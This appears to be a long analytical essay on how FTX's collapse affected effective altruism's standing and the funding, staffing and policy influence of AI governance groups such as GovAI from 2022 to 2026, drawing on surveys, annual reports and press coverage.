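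GovAI's legal host was under investigation for 17 months, including all of 2023, when officials most wanted advice on AI. The Commission's report does not mention GovAI or criticize any research. No official is known to have hesitated to appoint someone from a charity under investigation, though a cautious one might have.

### What effective altruists thought

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, working with the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed members of the movement about the crisis. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people, of whom 1,012 came from the movement's annual survey. Both organizations had received Future Fund awards, so the scandal involved them too.

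On average, respondents rated their satisfaction with the movement about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. An EA Forum commenter with access to the data reported that among 951 people who gave both ratings, 43 percent had become less satisfied and 4 percent more satisfied. Most of the declines were of a single point.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
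|---|---|---|
| The crisis gave me concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy | 25% | 66% |
| The movement has responded well so far | 47% | 21% |
| The movement should spend significant time on the crisis, at the cost of other priorities | 47% | 37% |
| I want the movement to look very different as a result | 39% | 42% |

Respondents lost more faith in people and institutions than in ideas. About 58 percent had new concerns about the movement's central organizations, and 31 percent had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Those who prioritized AI and other long-term risks were less troubled than those who prioritized global poverty. This was good for governance groups, which hired mostly from the less troubled camp.

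The most important result for their standing was that 38 percent had become less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism. In a smaller follow-up survey of 398 people a year later, about 31 percent had stopped using the movement's name while still promoting its projects or ideas, but only about 4 percent had stopped working on all of its projects. People who had left altogether were unlikely to answer either survey, so the true losses were probably larger. Still, many of those who stayed seem to have treated the name as the problem and carried on with the work. Dropping the name may have protected their careers, but it also exposed them to the later charge of hiding their origins in the movement.

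Kahn's fear about recruits is harder to test. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many people entering the field, kept rising after the collapse. Some of these applicants had presumably lost FTX money, and few worked on governance, so the rise is weak evidence that interest held up, though it is some evidence against people leaving the field in large numbers.

### What everyone else thought

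Most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism for the scandal to damage. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) estimated that about 16 percent of US adults would claim to have heard of it in October 2023. The estimate fell to about 3 percent after the pollsters checked whether people understood the term, and to about 1 percent after a stricter check. These numbers were roughly the same in May 2022, before the scandal.

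Students had heard of the movement more often but rarely connected it with FTX. Rethink Priorities surveyed students between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 (5.6 percent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a mid-2023 review of this and other evidence, also described a poll of university group organizers. They rated their worry about their group's image on campus at an average of 3.8 out of 10. Two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

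One reader pointed out that the student survey used the wrong question for measuring damage. Someone who first heard of effective altruism in a philosophy class and later thought less of it because of FTX would have answered "in a philosophy class". A direct question about concerns or negative opinions would have revealed more.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 US adults. Among those who clearly understood what effective altruism was, 51 percent viewed it positively and 38 percent negatively, according to *Pulse 2024*. Under a looser test of understanding, the figures were 70 percent and 22 percent. When Rethink Priorities repeated the poll in early 2025 with about 5,600 adults, 65 to 70 percent of those who knew of the movement viewed it positively. By then only 16 percent of adults had heard of FTX, three percentage points fewer than the year before.

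The 2025 poll contains the best evidence of lasting harm. Among people who clearly understood effective altruism, those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap was almost the same under the looser test of understanding. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups were small. If 1 to 2 percent of adults know of the movement, a sample of 5,600 contains only about 55 to 110 such people. People who have heard of FTX may also follow the news more closely and know of other criticisms, so FTX may account for only part of the difference.

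These polls have a more basic limitation as evidence about the standing of governance groups, whose work depends on a few thousand officials, legislative staff, journalists and academics. They are much more likely than the average voter to know about both effective altruism and FTX, and the 2025 result suggests that the damage was among people who knew about both. One reader of the 2023 review asked whether anyone planned to survey machine-learning researchers, academics in relevant fields or the Bay Area technology industry, and was told that no such plans were known.

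The evidence about people in policy is only hearsay. The review repeats a claim that they were "unusually spooked by FTX" and describes it as plausible, but one of its authors suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. Both could easily be true, since a researcher who wrongly expects a cold reception may still turn down a meeting or leave a former employer off a biography. The review's evidence about donors was also informal. Fundraisers reported that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about paying to build the movement, and guessed that fundraising for particular causes, which would have included AI governance, had hardly suffered.

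### Politico and the congressional fellows

Governance groups faced their most damaging press in October 2023, when Politico reported that a different donor, Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help lead work on AI legislation, and each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI.

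The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Critics objected that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to Anthropic and to OpenAI, to which it had committed $30 million in 2017.

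Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and places them in government offices and think tanks for one or two years. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the program and provided almost $3 million for its first class, but according to Zwetsloot it had been "really hands-off". Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. Zwetsloot added that former employees of AI companies were sometimes among the companies' sharpest critics.

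This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy was giving the fellows orders, but it doesn't fully answer Kemp's older complaint. A funder that chooses which programs exist doesn't need to instruct anyone, because it can support people who already share its concerns. But congressional offices had few other ways to get technical staff, and Horizon paid most of its fellows a base salary of $105,000, far less than they could have earned at a technology company. By Lazzaro's own account, five of the largest technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, which makes the influence of a dozen or so fellows seem modest.

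Bankman-Fried's trial had begun in New York earlier that month, giving critics an easy opportunity to discredit the fellows through FTX. Lazzaro mentioned neither FTX nor Flynn, and presented the fellowships as a case of Silicon Valley using its money to shape its own regulation. The Chronicle's interviewer asked Zwetsloot about Open Philanthropy, long-term risks and the revolving door with AI companies, but not about FTX. Politico later published more on the subject, in what *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles* describes as a series about non-profits connected to AI safety and effective altruism.

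Governance groups would probably have faced this scrutiny even if FTX had never failed. ChatGPT had made AI regulation a contest with large commercial stakes, so reporters asked who was paying the people who advised Congress. FTX's collapse may still have made the groups' funding look worse, because the field lost one of its two large, separate donors and critics could then trace an even larger share of the money to Moskovitz and Tuna.

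### "Effective altruist" as an accusation

By 2025 the dispute had moved to chip exports, and the political positions had shifted. In August Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office had worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

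The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced the bill's connections to the movement. Horizon had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations, had given it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's co-founder and another senior employee had worked at a Georgetown think tank founded by Jason Matheny, who later ran the RAND Corporation and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Two of Horizon's profiles of its fellows mentioned work on export controls.

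None of this shows that a fellow wrote the bill. Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked. A person close to Horizon said that its fellows held a wide range of views on export controls, and some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon repeated that host offices directed the fellows' work and that its donors, like its fellows, came from across the political spectrum. The newspaper acknowledged that national security hawks also favoured export controls. The label was useful to opponents because it let them treat a view that many conservatives held for their own reasons as one billionaire's project.

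In 2023 critics had feared that the fellows would protect AI companies from regulation. Now the complaint was that the fellows were helping to restrict sales by one of the industry's largest companies. The Examiner also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". His objection fitted the earlier dispute better, since chip companies had good reason to oppose export controls. Critics in both disputes distrusted private money in public offices, and FTX did not create that distrust.

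The Washington Examiner also applied the label to journalism. Its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* noted that Open Philanthropy had given $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, and listed articles critical of AI that the outlet had published since. Open Philanthropy had described the grant as support for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The order of events does not show that the money influenced the articles.

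The Examiner's article on Horizon, like Lazzaro's column two years earlier, made its case without mentioning FTX or Bankman-Fried. Its own figures suggest that lawmakers were willing to accept Horizon's help despite its association with effective altruism. Horizon had by then placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, as well as in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce.

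## What governance groups could deliver after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months officials in Washington, London and Brussels wanted more advice on AI than the field could easily give. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that governments and companies now felt they had to act, but most were unsure what to do. They had few concrete proposals to choose from and struggled to hire people who could write better ones.

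The demand came from several directions in 2023:

- April and May: The US Commerce Department asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and the White House science office asked what the country's priorities for AI should be. GovAI answered both.
- 14 June: The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, with rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT.
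- 25 July: The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee and cited a paper that GovAI researchers had helped to write.
- 30 October: President Biden signed a long executive order telling federal agencies to study and manage a wide range of AI risks.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, attended by 28 countries. On its first day Anton Korinek, an economist at GovAI, submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI and jobs.
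- All year: GovAI saw more vacancies for AI governance staff than ever before. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was among the employers that took on its former fellows.

### The organizations compared

The groups that might have met this demand had very different histories with FTX.

| Organization | FTX money | Staff and finances | AI governance work in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | No listed award | 12 seasonal fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023; spent $3.9 million in 2023 | About 50 papers and reports; advice and staff for the UK government |
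| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million received | $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2022 | Statement on extinction risk |
| Legal Priorities Project | Awards of $1.18 million | Equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff over 2022 and 6.7 in January 2023; spent about $1.1 million in 2022 | Legal research, increasingly on AI |
| Simon Institute | Award of $820,000 | No comparable figures | Work with the United Nations system |
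| Rethink Priorities | Award of $700,000 | Expected to spend about $7.5 million in 2022 | Turned its AI policy team into a separate institute |
| AI Impacts | Award of up to $250,000, never paid | Two staff at the start of 2022 and seven at the end; $662,000 in hand that December | A larger survey of AI researchers |
| Future of Life Institute | No listed award | Spent $4.4 million in 2022 from an endowment | Open letter on pausing AI development; lobbying on the EU's AI Act |

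GovAI had little direct exposure to FTX, since no FTX grant to it appears on the Future Fund's public list or in the EA Forum wiki's account of its funding. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors and $1.1 million on overheads. It had $4.2 million from new donations and earlier commitments, so it did not run short. Open Philanthropy, still its largest donor, gave it $3 million in general support in May 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023). That figure comes from a July 2024 update, so the original grant may have been a different size.

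The British half of Effective Ventures, whose financial year ends in June, held part of GovAI's money. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) shows that GovAI spent £0.68 million through it in its first eight months outside Oxford and £2.09 million in the following year. GovAI's monthly spending there thus doubled in the year that FTX failed. To pay for this, GovAI let its British balance fall from £2.15 million to £1.23 million, or about six months of its later British spending. But it was not desperate for money. The year after that, it returned an unspent £166,235 from a Long-Term Future Fund grant for an employee's costs, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Notes to the Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

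GovAI's host reported about 53 GovAI publications, reports and working papers for 2023, along with 35 opinion articles, blog posts and comments to officials. GovAI's own list has only 37 papers and reports and 22 shorter pieces, even though it also covers the first three months of 2024. The host's higher count may include work by affiliates and fellows. Citations of GovAI's research rose from under 1,350 in 2022 to just under 1,800 in 2023, though many were probably to older papers.

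Some of this work was close to what officials were asking for. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper with 24 authors, gave three reasons why the most capable general-purpose models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and the same abilities soon spread to other models and users. The paper called for safety standards and considered ways to enforce them, including licences for developers. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would have needed licences but could have afforded the cost more easily than a small competitor.

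Another GovAI report, with 22 authors, concluded that publishing AI models for anyone to download and modify had usually done more good than harm, but that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models likely to appear soon. GovAI also proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should check who their customers are, much as banks do. The US government was exploring such a rule by early 2024, but it had its own reasons, including enforcing its chip export controls, so GovAI's paper may have made little difference.

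GovAI was best placed in Britain, where it wrote memos for officials and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the government prepared for the summit and set up its AI Safety Institute. Garfinkel and a colleague, Lennart Heim, also published suggested goals for the summit. Only two years earlier, a GovAI staff member had described most of the group's work as fairly foundational. GovAI was weaker in Washington, where Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung met policymakers but the group had no permanent team during Congress's busiest year yet on AI. It hoped to hire one or two researchers there in 2024.

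The collapse did take up some of GovAI's managers' time. In November 2023, the month of the summit, Effective Ventures decided to break itself up, so GovAI had to plan new legal entities in Britain and the United States. It expected the move to take a lot of staff time in 2024. Its chief of staff had been covering the vacant head of operations role since the summer. The timing was awkward, but GovAI expected independence to make international work easier.

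### Groups that had counted on FTX money

The Center for AI Safety had received far more from FTX than any governance group on the Future Fund's public list, yet it organized 2023's best-known public statement on AI risk. The statement, published on 30 May, was a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Garfinkel cited the company heads' signatures as one sign that concern about AI had grown quickly that year.

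Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a $5.16 million grant to the center in November 2022, about four fifths of the $6.5 million FTX is known to have sent. The record gives only the month, so the decision may have come before or after the bankruptcy. The center's one-sentence statement is not evidence that it had lost nothing, since a statement takes few resources compared with a research program. The center also could not know until November 2024 whether the FTX estate would sue for the $6.5 million.

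The Legal Priorities Project, which later renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI, produced seven peer-reviewed papers in 2022 with the equivalent of only 3.6 full-time researchers. Its director, Christoph Winter, co-wrote GovAI's report on publishing AI models. Governments were now drafting AI laws and needed lawyers who understood the technology, but in early 2023 the group was still raising money to keep the staff it had.

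Rethink Priorities had planned to build a permanent AI governance team in 2023. That team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Rethink Priorities continued to house. Two of its researchers, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien, wrote an analysis of AI companies' new safety commitments for GovAI's blog, and their colleague Michael Aird co-wrote the report on publishing models. The loss of FTX money therefore did not stop the team from working on the main issues of the year. Rethink Priorities had warned that some promising new projects would have to wait for funding, but it did not say which, so the effect on AI policy in particular is unclear.

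The Simon Institute's subject also became more prominent. The UN secretary-general appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and governments were negotiating a global agreement on digital technology that would cover AI. A small group in Geneva that already knew the UN system could be useful to diplomats with little technical background. It is uncertain how much of the $820,000 the institute had received, so it is also uncertain how much more it could have done with the full amount.

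FTX's collapse could close a project that had no other funder. Effective Ventures stated in its 2023 report that the projects affected by the bankruptcy had all adjusted their plans or found other money, but the notes to the same accounts mention Project Solve, a program for young people that closed because FTX had been its only funder. Although Project Solve did not work on AI governance, a governance group with the same finances would probably have closed too.

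### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, ran a survey that became one of the Future Fund's most visible contributions to the debate in 2023, although the fund never paid for it. The fund had listed an award of up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey of AI researchers. Stewart and Grace (2022) wrote in December that AI Impacts never received the expected grant because FTX collapsed. By then AI Impacts had published the results and paid participants about $30,000. It invited donors to cover this cost in return for a share of the "moral credit", and still thanked the fund's former staff for encouraging the project.

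Excluding the unpaid grant also lowers the most the Future Fund could have paid for governance work, on the wide count, from $4.365 million to $4.115 million.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The team randomly divided these researchers between its own survey and another group's, then contacted about 4,271 people whose email addresses it could find. It received 738 responses, some partial, between 12 June and 3 August 2022, for a response rate of 17 percent. Each participant saw a random subset of the questions.

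Many of the questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| When will there be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence? | 2059 |
| How likely is its long-run effect on humanity to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | Median 5%, mean 14% |
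| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5% |
| How likely is human inability to control future AI to cause the same outcome? | Median 10% |
| Should society give AI safety research higher priority? | 69% said "more" or "much more" |

The answers about extinction are inconsistent. The median probability given for extinction through losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. AI Impacts pointed out that different random groups had answered the two questions, so chance might explain the gap. It also suggested that people may find a specific story more believable than a general category. Whatever the reason, the medians do not precisely measure what researchers believe.

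AI Impacts listed nine press pieces from 2023 that cited the survey, five in The New York Times and the others in Bloomberg, The Economist, Politico and Vox. Several concerned policy, including Noah Feldman's Bloomberg column on regulating AI and Samuel Hammond's call in Politico for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. In one of the New York Times pieces, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote that the survey had asked over 700 leading researchers about AI risk, and that half of them put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

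That gave the survey too much weight. The 10 percent median came from the question about losing control, which only 162 people answered. Another 149 answered the general question about extinction. Even if the 162 were a perfectly random sample, the 95 percent margin of error on "half" would be about 8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162)). AI Impacts had put these questions only to random subsets, so it would also be wrong to treat everyone else as having refused to answer.

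Harari and colleagues could have made a similar claim more safely by citing the broader question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, on which 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. However, extinction was only the example given of such an outcome, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. On average, respondents gave good outcomes a 50 percent chance and bad ones 31 percent, so a columnist could also have quoted the survey to reassure readers.

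The low response rate is another weakness, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts explained in its methods *FAQ* that it had obscured the topic in the invitation, paid participants and sent many reminders. It also asked similar questions in different ways, because wording had changed the answers in earlier surveys. These precautions probably reduced the bias from worried people choosing to take part, but they could not make machine-learning researchers good at predicting events decades away, which is a different skill from building AI systems.

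AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023, after a year of ChatGPT. It received responses from 2,778 researchers, drawn from six conferences and journals instead of two. The forecast date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, to 2047. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5 percent, as in 2016 and 2022. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or an outcome about as bad. The 5 percent median was therefore not a fluke of the smaller survey, though both surveys could share the same biases.

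The collapse left AI Impacts with a $30,000 bill and the harder problem of finding more funding. It had hired five people in 2022 and had $662,000 that December, enough for five to eight months. It wanted another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023. The higher amount might pay for an additional researcher, another summer of interns, more travel and training, and better salaries. The projects its six interns worked on in 2022 included the survey, so losing the internship program could have reduced the group's research as well as the number of people entering the field.

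### A group with money already in the bank

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and other powerful technologies, had no listed award from the Future Fund and did not need one. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a large unconditional gift, and it kept part of this as an endowment. According to the institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023), it raised only about $10,000 in 2022 and spent $4.4 million. It too relied heavily on a cryptocurrency fortune, but it had already received the money and its donor had not gone bankrupt.

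The institute could therefore act quickly after ChatGPT. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The letter drew thousands of signatures and extensive press coverage. No major laboratory announced such a pause, and more money for the institute would probably not have changed that.

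In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, the institute urged the European Commission to address general-purpose AI in the AI Act. Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council of member governments, instead proposed to exclude such systems. France reversed that proposal in May 2022, when it held the presidency, and the Parliament's 2023 version kept requirements for developers of these systems. The institute called its role "instrumental", but many other groups lobbied on the act, and ChatGPT made the proposed exclusion look out of date.

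The campaign had cost relatively little. In 2022, the institute spent roughly $440,000 on advocacy in the EU and $220,000 in the United States, or 10 and 5 percent of its total spending. It also ran a newsletter on the AI Act with nearly 14,000 subscribers. A policy group could therefore reach a large audience for less than the Simon Institute's Future Fund award. But this work had begun more than a year before ChatGPT, and a group that received the same sum in early 2023 would not have had that head start.

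The institute is a useful but imperfect comparison, because it campaigned openly for particular rules, whereas GovAI mainly did research and gave advice. GovAI is in some ways the closer match for the Legal Priorities Project, since both produced policy research and neither had an endowment. GovAI grew quickly in 2023 while the Legal Priorities Project was still trying to secure its existing jobs. But GovAI was also larger, better known and close to the British officials organizing the summit, so its lack of FTX exposure can explain only part of the difference.

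### Why the groups could not do more

Damaged reputation seems the weakest explanation for the limits these groups met. GovAI lent staff to the British government while the Charity Commission was investigating its legal host. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement from a group that FTX had funded, though the FTX estate's attempt to subpoena that group became public only five months later. In January 2024 GovAI joined a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, but this is weaker evidence of trust because the consortium included more than 200 organizations.

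The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank on large-scale disasters, noted in its *2022 Annual Report* (2022) that FTX's collapse had led reporters to take an interest in organizations in its field. Still, these are all cases in which someone took part or paid attention. If an official quietly left a group off an invitation list because of FTX, no annual report would mention it.

The loss of funding limited the exposed groups, especially in the first half of 2023. AI Impacts had less than eight months of money in the bank, so it could not safely promise a new researcher two years of work. The Legal Priorities Project had to raise a full year's budget before it could consider growing. Both had to look for money just as the questions they studied became urgent. GovAI, by contrast, had funds to spend but still lacked people in Washington and had gaps in its management.

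GovAI was shorter of trained people than of money. Heim joined as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and within about two years was regularly advising policymakers on computing hardware. He then left to lead a team at RAND, an American research organization. Emma Bluemke, who had built up the fellowships, and Anne le Roux, who had helped set up GovAI outside Oxford, both went to Anthropic. The field kept some of this expertise, since RAND also advises governments, but GovAI had to find and train replacements.

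Many people wanted to enter the field. AI Impacts had more than 250 applicants for its new posts in 2022, and the Legal Priorities Project made one hire from 79 applications. Few people already knew enough to advise a minister or supervise someone else. GovAI planned to take 37 seasonal fellows in 2024, but expected to need outside supervisors to expand much further.

The careers of GovAI's former fellows support its claim about this shortage, although GovAI had an interest in emphasizing it because training people was one of the organization's two main activities and a reason for donors to support it. Of its first group of research scholars, one was leading a team at the British think tank Demos, another was running a major project at RAND, and a third had founded an organization for talks between American and Chinese researchers. Employers had given considerable responsibility to people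 with only a year or two in the field.

If a promising newcomer takes about two years to become an adviser, most of the experts available in 2023 had entered the field by 2021, before the Future Fund existed. The fund's collapse could hardly have reduced their number, though it could have discouraged some from staying or left a group unable to match a company's salary. The field more likely lost people who would have started training in 2023 and become useful around 2025.

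These effects are hard to separate from everything else that changed that winter. ChatGPT brought applicants and attention from officials to the whole field, including groups that had lost FTX money. Open Philanthropy was also increasing its support for GovAI. Its grant of about $2.5 million was meant to last two years from December 2021, but it gave another $3 million after only 17 months. By mid-2024 it was about to commit enough to cover most of GovAI's costs for two more years.

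The effect of the collapse should therefore be measured against how much the groups would have grown if the Future Fund had still been making grants when ChatGPT arrived. Comparing 2022 with 2023 would make the collapse look almost harmless, because the groups with usable figures mostly grew. The fund's regrantors could approve a project within days, and in early 2023 they would have had many more governance projects to choose from than in spring 2022. They might have paid for the Legal Priorities Project's new lawyers or another summer of interns at AI Impacts, but they could not have supplied GovAI with a team of experienced advisers in Washington in time for the Senate's July hearings.

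## Dependence on a few donors, 2024 to 2026

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew through 2023 on money from a few donors, and its leaders thought this left it too exposed. In the spring of 2024 they committed to finding more donors and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year. They were also about to accept an Open Philanthropy grant that would cover most of GovAI's costs for two years.

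### GovAI's largest donor

GovAI had still not hired a fundraiser when it published its *Annual Report 2024*. In that report, its leaders expected to hire one in 2025 and repeated that they wanted to rely less on a small number of donors. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not mention this aim, and lists no fundraiser among the many people who joined that year.

GovAI names its large donors but not the amounts they gave, so Open Philanthropy's share has to be worked out from its own records. *GovAI general support 2024* records a $2.5 million grant, and *GovAI general support November 2024* records another $400,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy also listed $600,000 over three years, probably from 2024. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists two more grants worth $2,995,207.

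| Year | GovAI's spending | Known Open Philanthropy grants | Other large donors GovAI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | $3.0 million | Waking Up Foundation, Fickel Family Foundation, one anonymous donor |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | $3.5 million | Longview Philanthropy, Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV, several anonymous donors |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | $3.0 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy |

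The known grants total $9.5 million, or about 43 percent of the $21.9 million GovAI spent over the three years. The single-year ratios fall from 77 to 25 percent, but they are misleading because some grants were meant to last several years. Any grants later in 2025 would raise the share. Open Philanthropy's grant in the year to June 2022 was about a third of GovAI's income for that year, so there is no clear sign that GovAI became less dependent on it.

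GovAI also stood to lose more money. This one donor's funding equaled 43 percent of GovAI's 2025 spending, so losing it would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, more than GovAI spent in all of 2023.

### The field's largest donor

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving partly to attract donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* had explained that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, was nearing the level of spending needed to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. The obvious way for Open Philanthropy to grow was therefore to help other donors.

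*AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest on the EA Forum, has the best recent figures on who funds AI safety, though many of them are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Various donors it advises |
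| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not stated |
| Smaller funders | About $30 million | About $60 million | Various |

On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from about 72 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in 2026, while total funding more than triples to about $1.8 billion. A standard measure of concentration divides 1 by the sum of the squares of each funder's share, which gives an equivalent number of equal-sized funders. By that measure, the field had about 1.8 funders in 2025 and should have about 2.7 in 2026.

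The field was becoming less concentrated, but most of the change comes from two uncertain estimates. The digest's compiler estimated Longview's total by doubling its growth in the first half of the year, and guessed how much of the OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion in giving would go to AI safety. Money that one funder gives through another can also be counted twice. The table combines governance with technical research and leaves out government money. GovAI's last three annual reports list no government among its large donors.

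Grantmaking staff were about as concentrated as the money. Coefficient employed about 70 of the roughly 109 people counted in the digest across all these funders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by Coefficient staff, says they were also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Those donors could keep giving if Moskovitz's fortune collapsed, but they offer less protection against Coefficient's mistakes if they rely on its advice.

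A commenter on the post named five organizations that could each use another $10 million and asked why they still had funding gaps. Coefficient replied, in part, that such groups were often trying to diversify their funding, and that money from other funders was scarcer than its own.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it held a concentrated share of the field's funding and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It thought having varied donors mattered most in policy, where conservative groups benefit from conservative donors and European groups from European donors. Many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money from any one source. If a group accepts at most half its budget from Coefficient, each new dollar from another donor lets it take another dollar from Coefficient. But if it loses an outside donor, it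 must either break its limit or give up an equal amount from Coefficient. Coefficient also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches.

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) argued for building new funders similar in size to Coefficient Giving. Lewars, who runs a firm that advises major donors and so would benefit from this, proposed asking whether anyone could replace a group's main funder if it withdrew. For many of Coefficient's grantees, Lewars thought, no one could. Lewars had sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?"

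More funders would also make it more likely that a harmful project gets funded, because it needs only one of them to approve it. If 15 funders decided independently and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly backing a project, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54 percent. This is a concern in AI governance, where even experienced grantmakers may not know whether a policy raises or lowers risk. Lewars replied that a handful of large funders could consult each other, and that a single funder can make the same mistake with nobody to dissuade it. This reply is persuasive if there are two or three new funders, but less so if there are fifteen.

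### What became of FTX's Anthropic shares

FTX's investment in Anthropic became very valuable, though not for FTX. Alameda invested $500 million in October 2021 for about 13.56 percent of the company, which then had about 40 employees, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026). By 2024 the stake had fallen to 7.84 percent. The FTX estate sold all 44.5 million shares that year in two rounds for about $1.336 billion, or roughly $30 a share. This was over $800 million more than Alameda had paid.

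Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) valued FTX's former stake at $43.3 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, about 32 times what the estate had received for it. That calculation is correct only if each share had become ten since the sale. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gave a much higher figure, $117.6 billion. It applied the 7.84 percent stake to a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ignored the shares Anthropic issued after 2024, which would have reduced the holding to just under 3 percent of the company by the time it went public.

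The gain went to those who bought shares from the estate and kept them. They included Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*.

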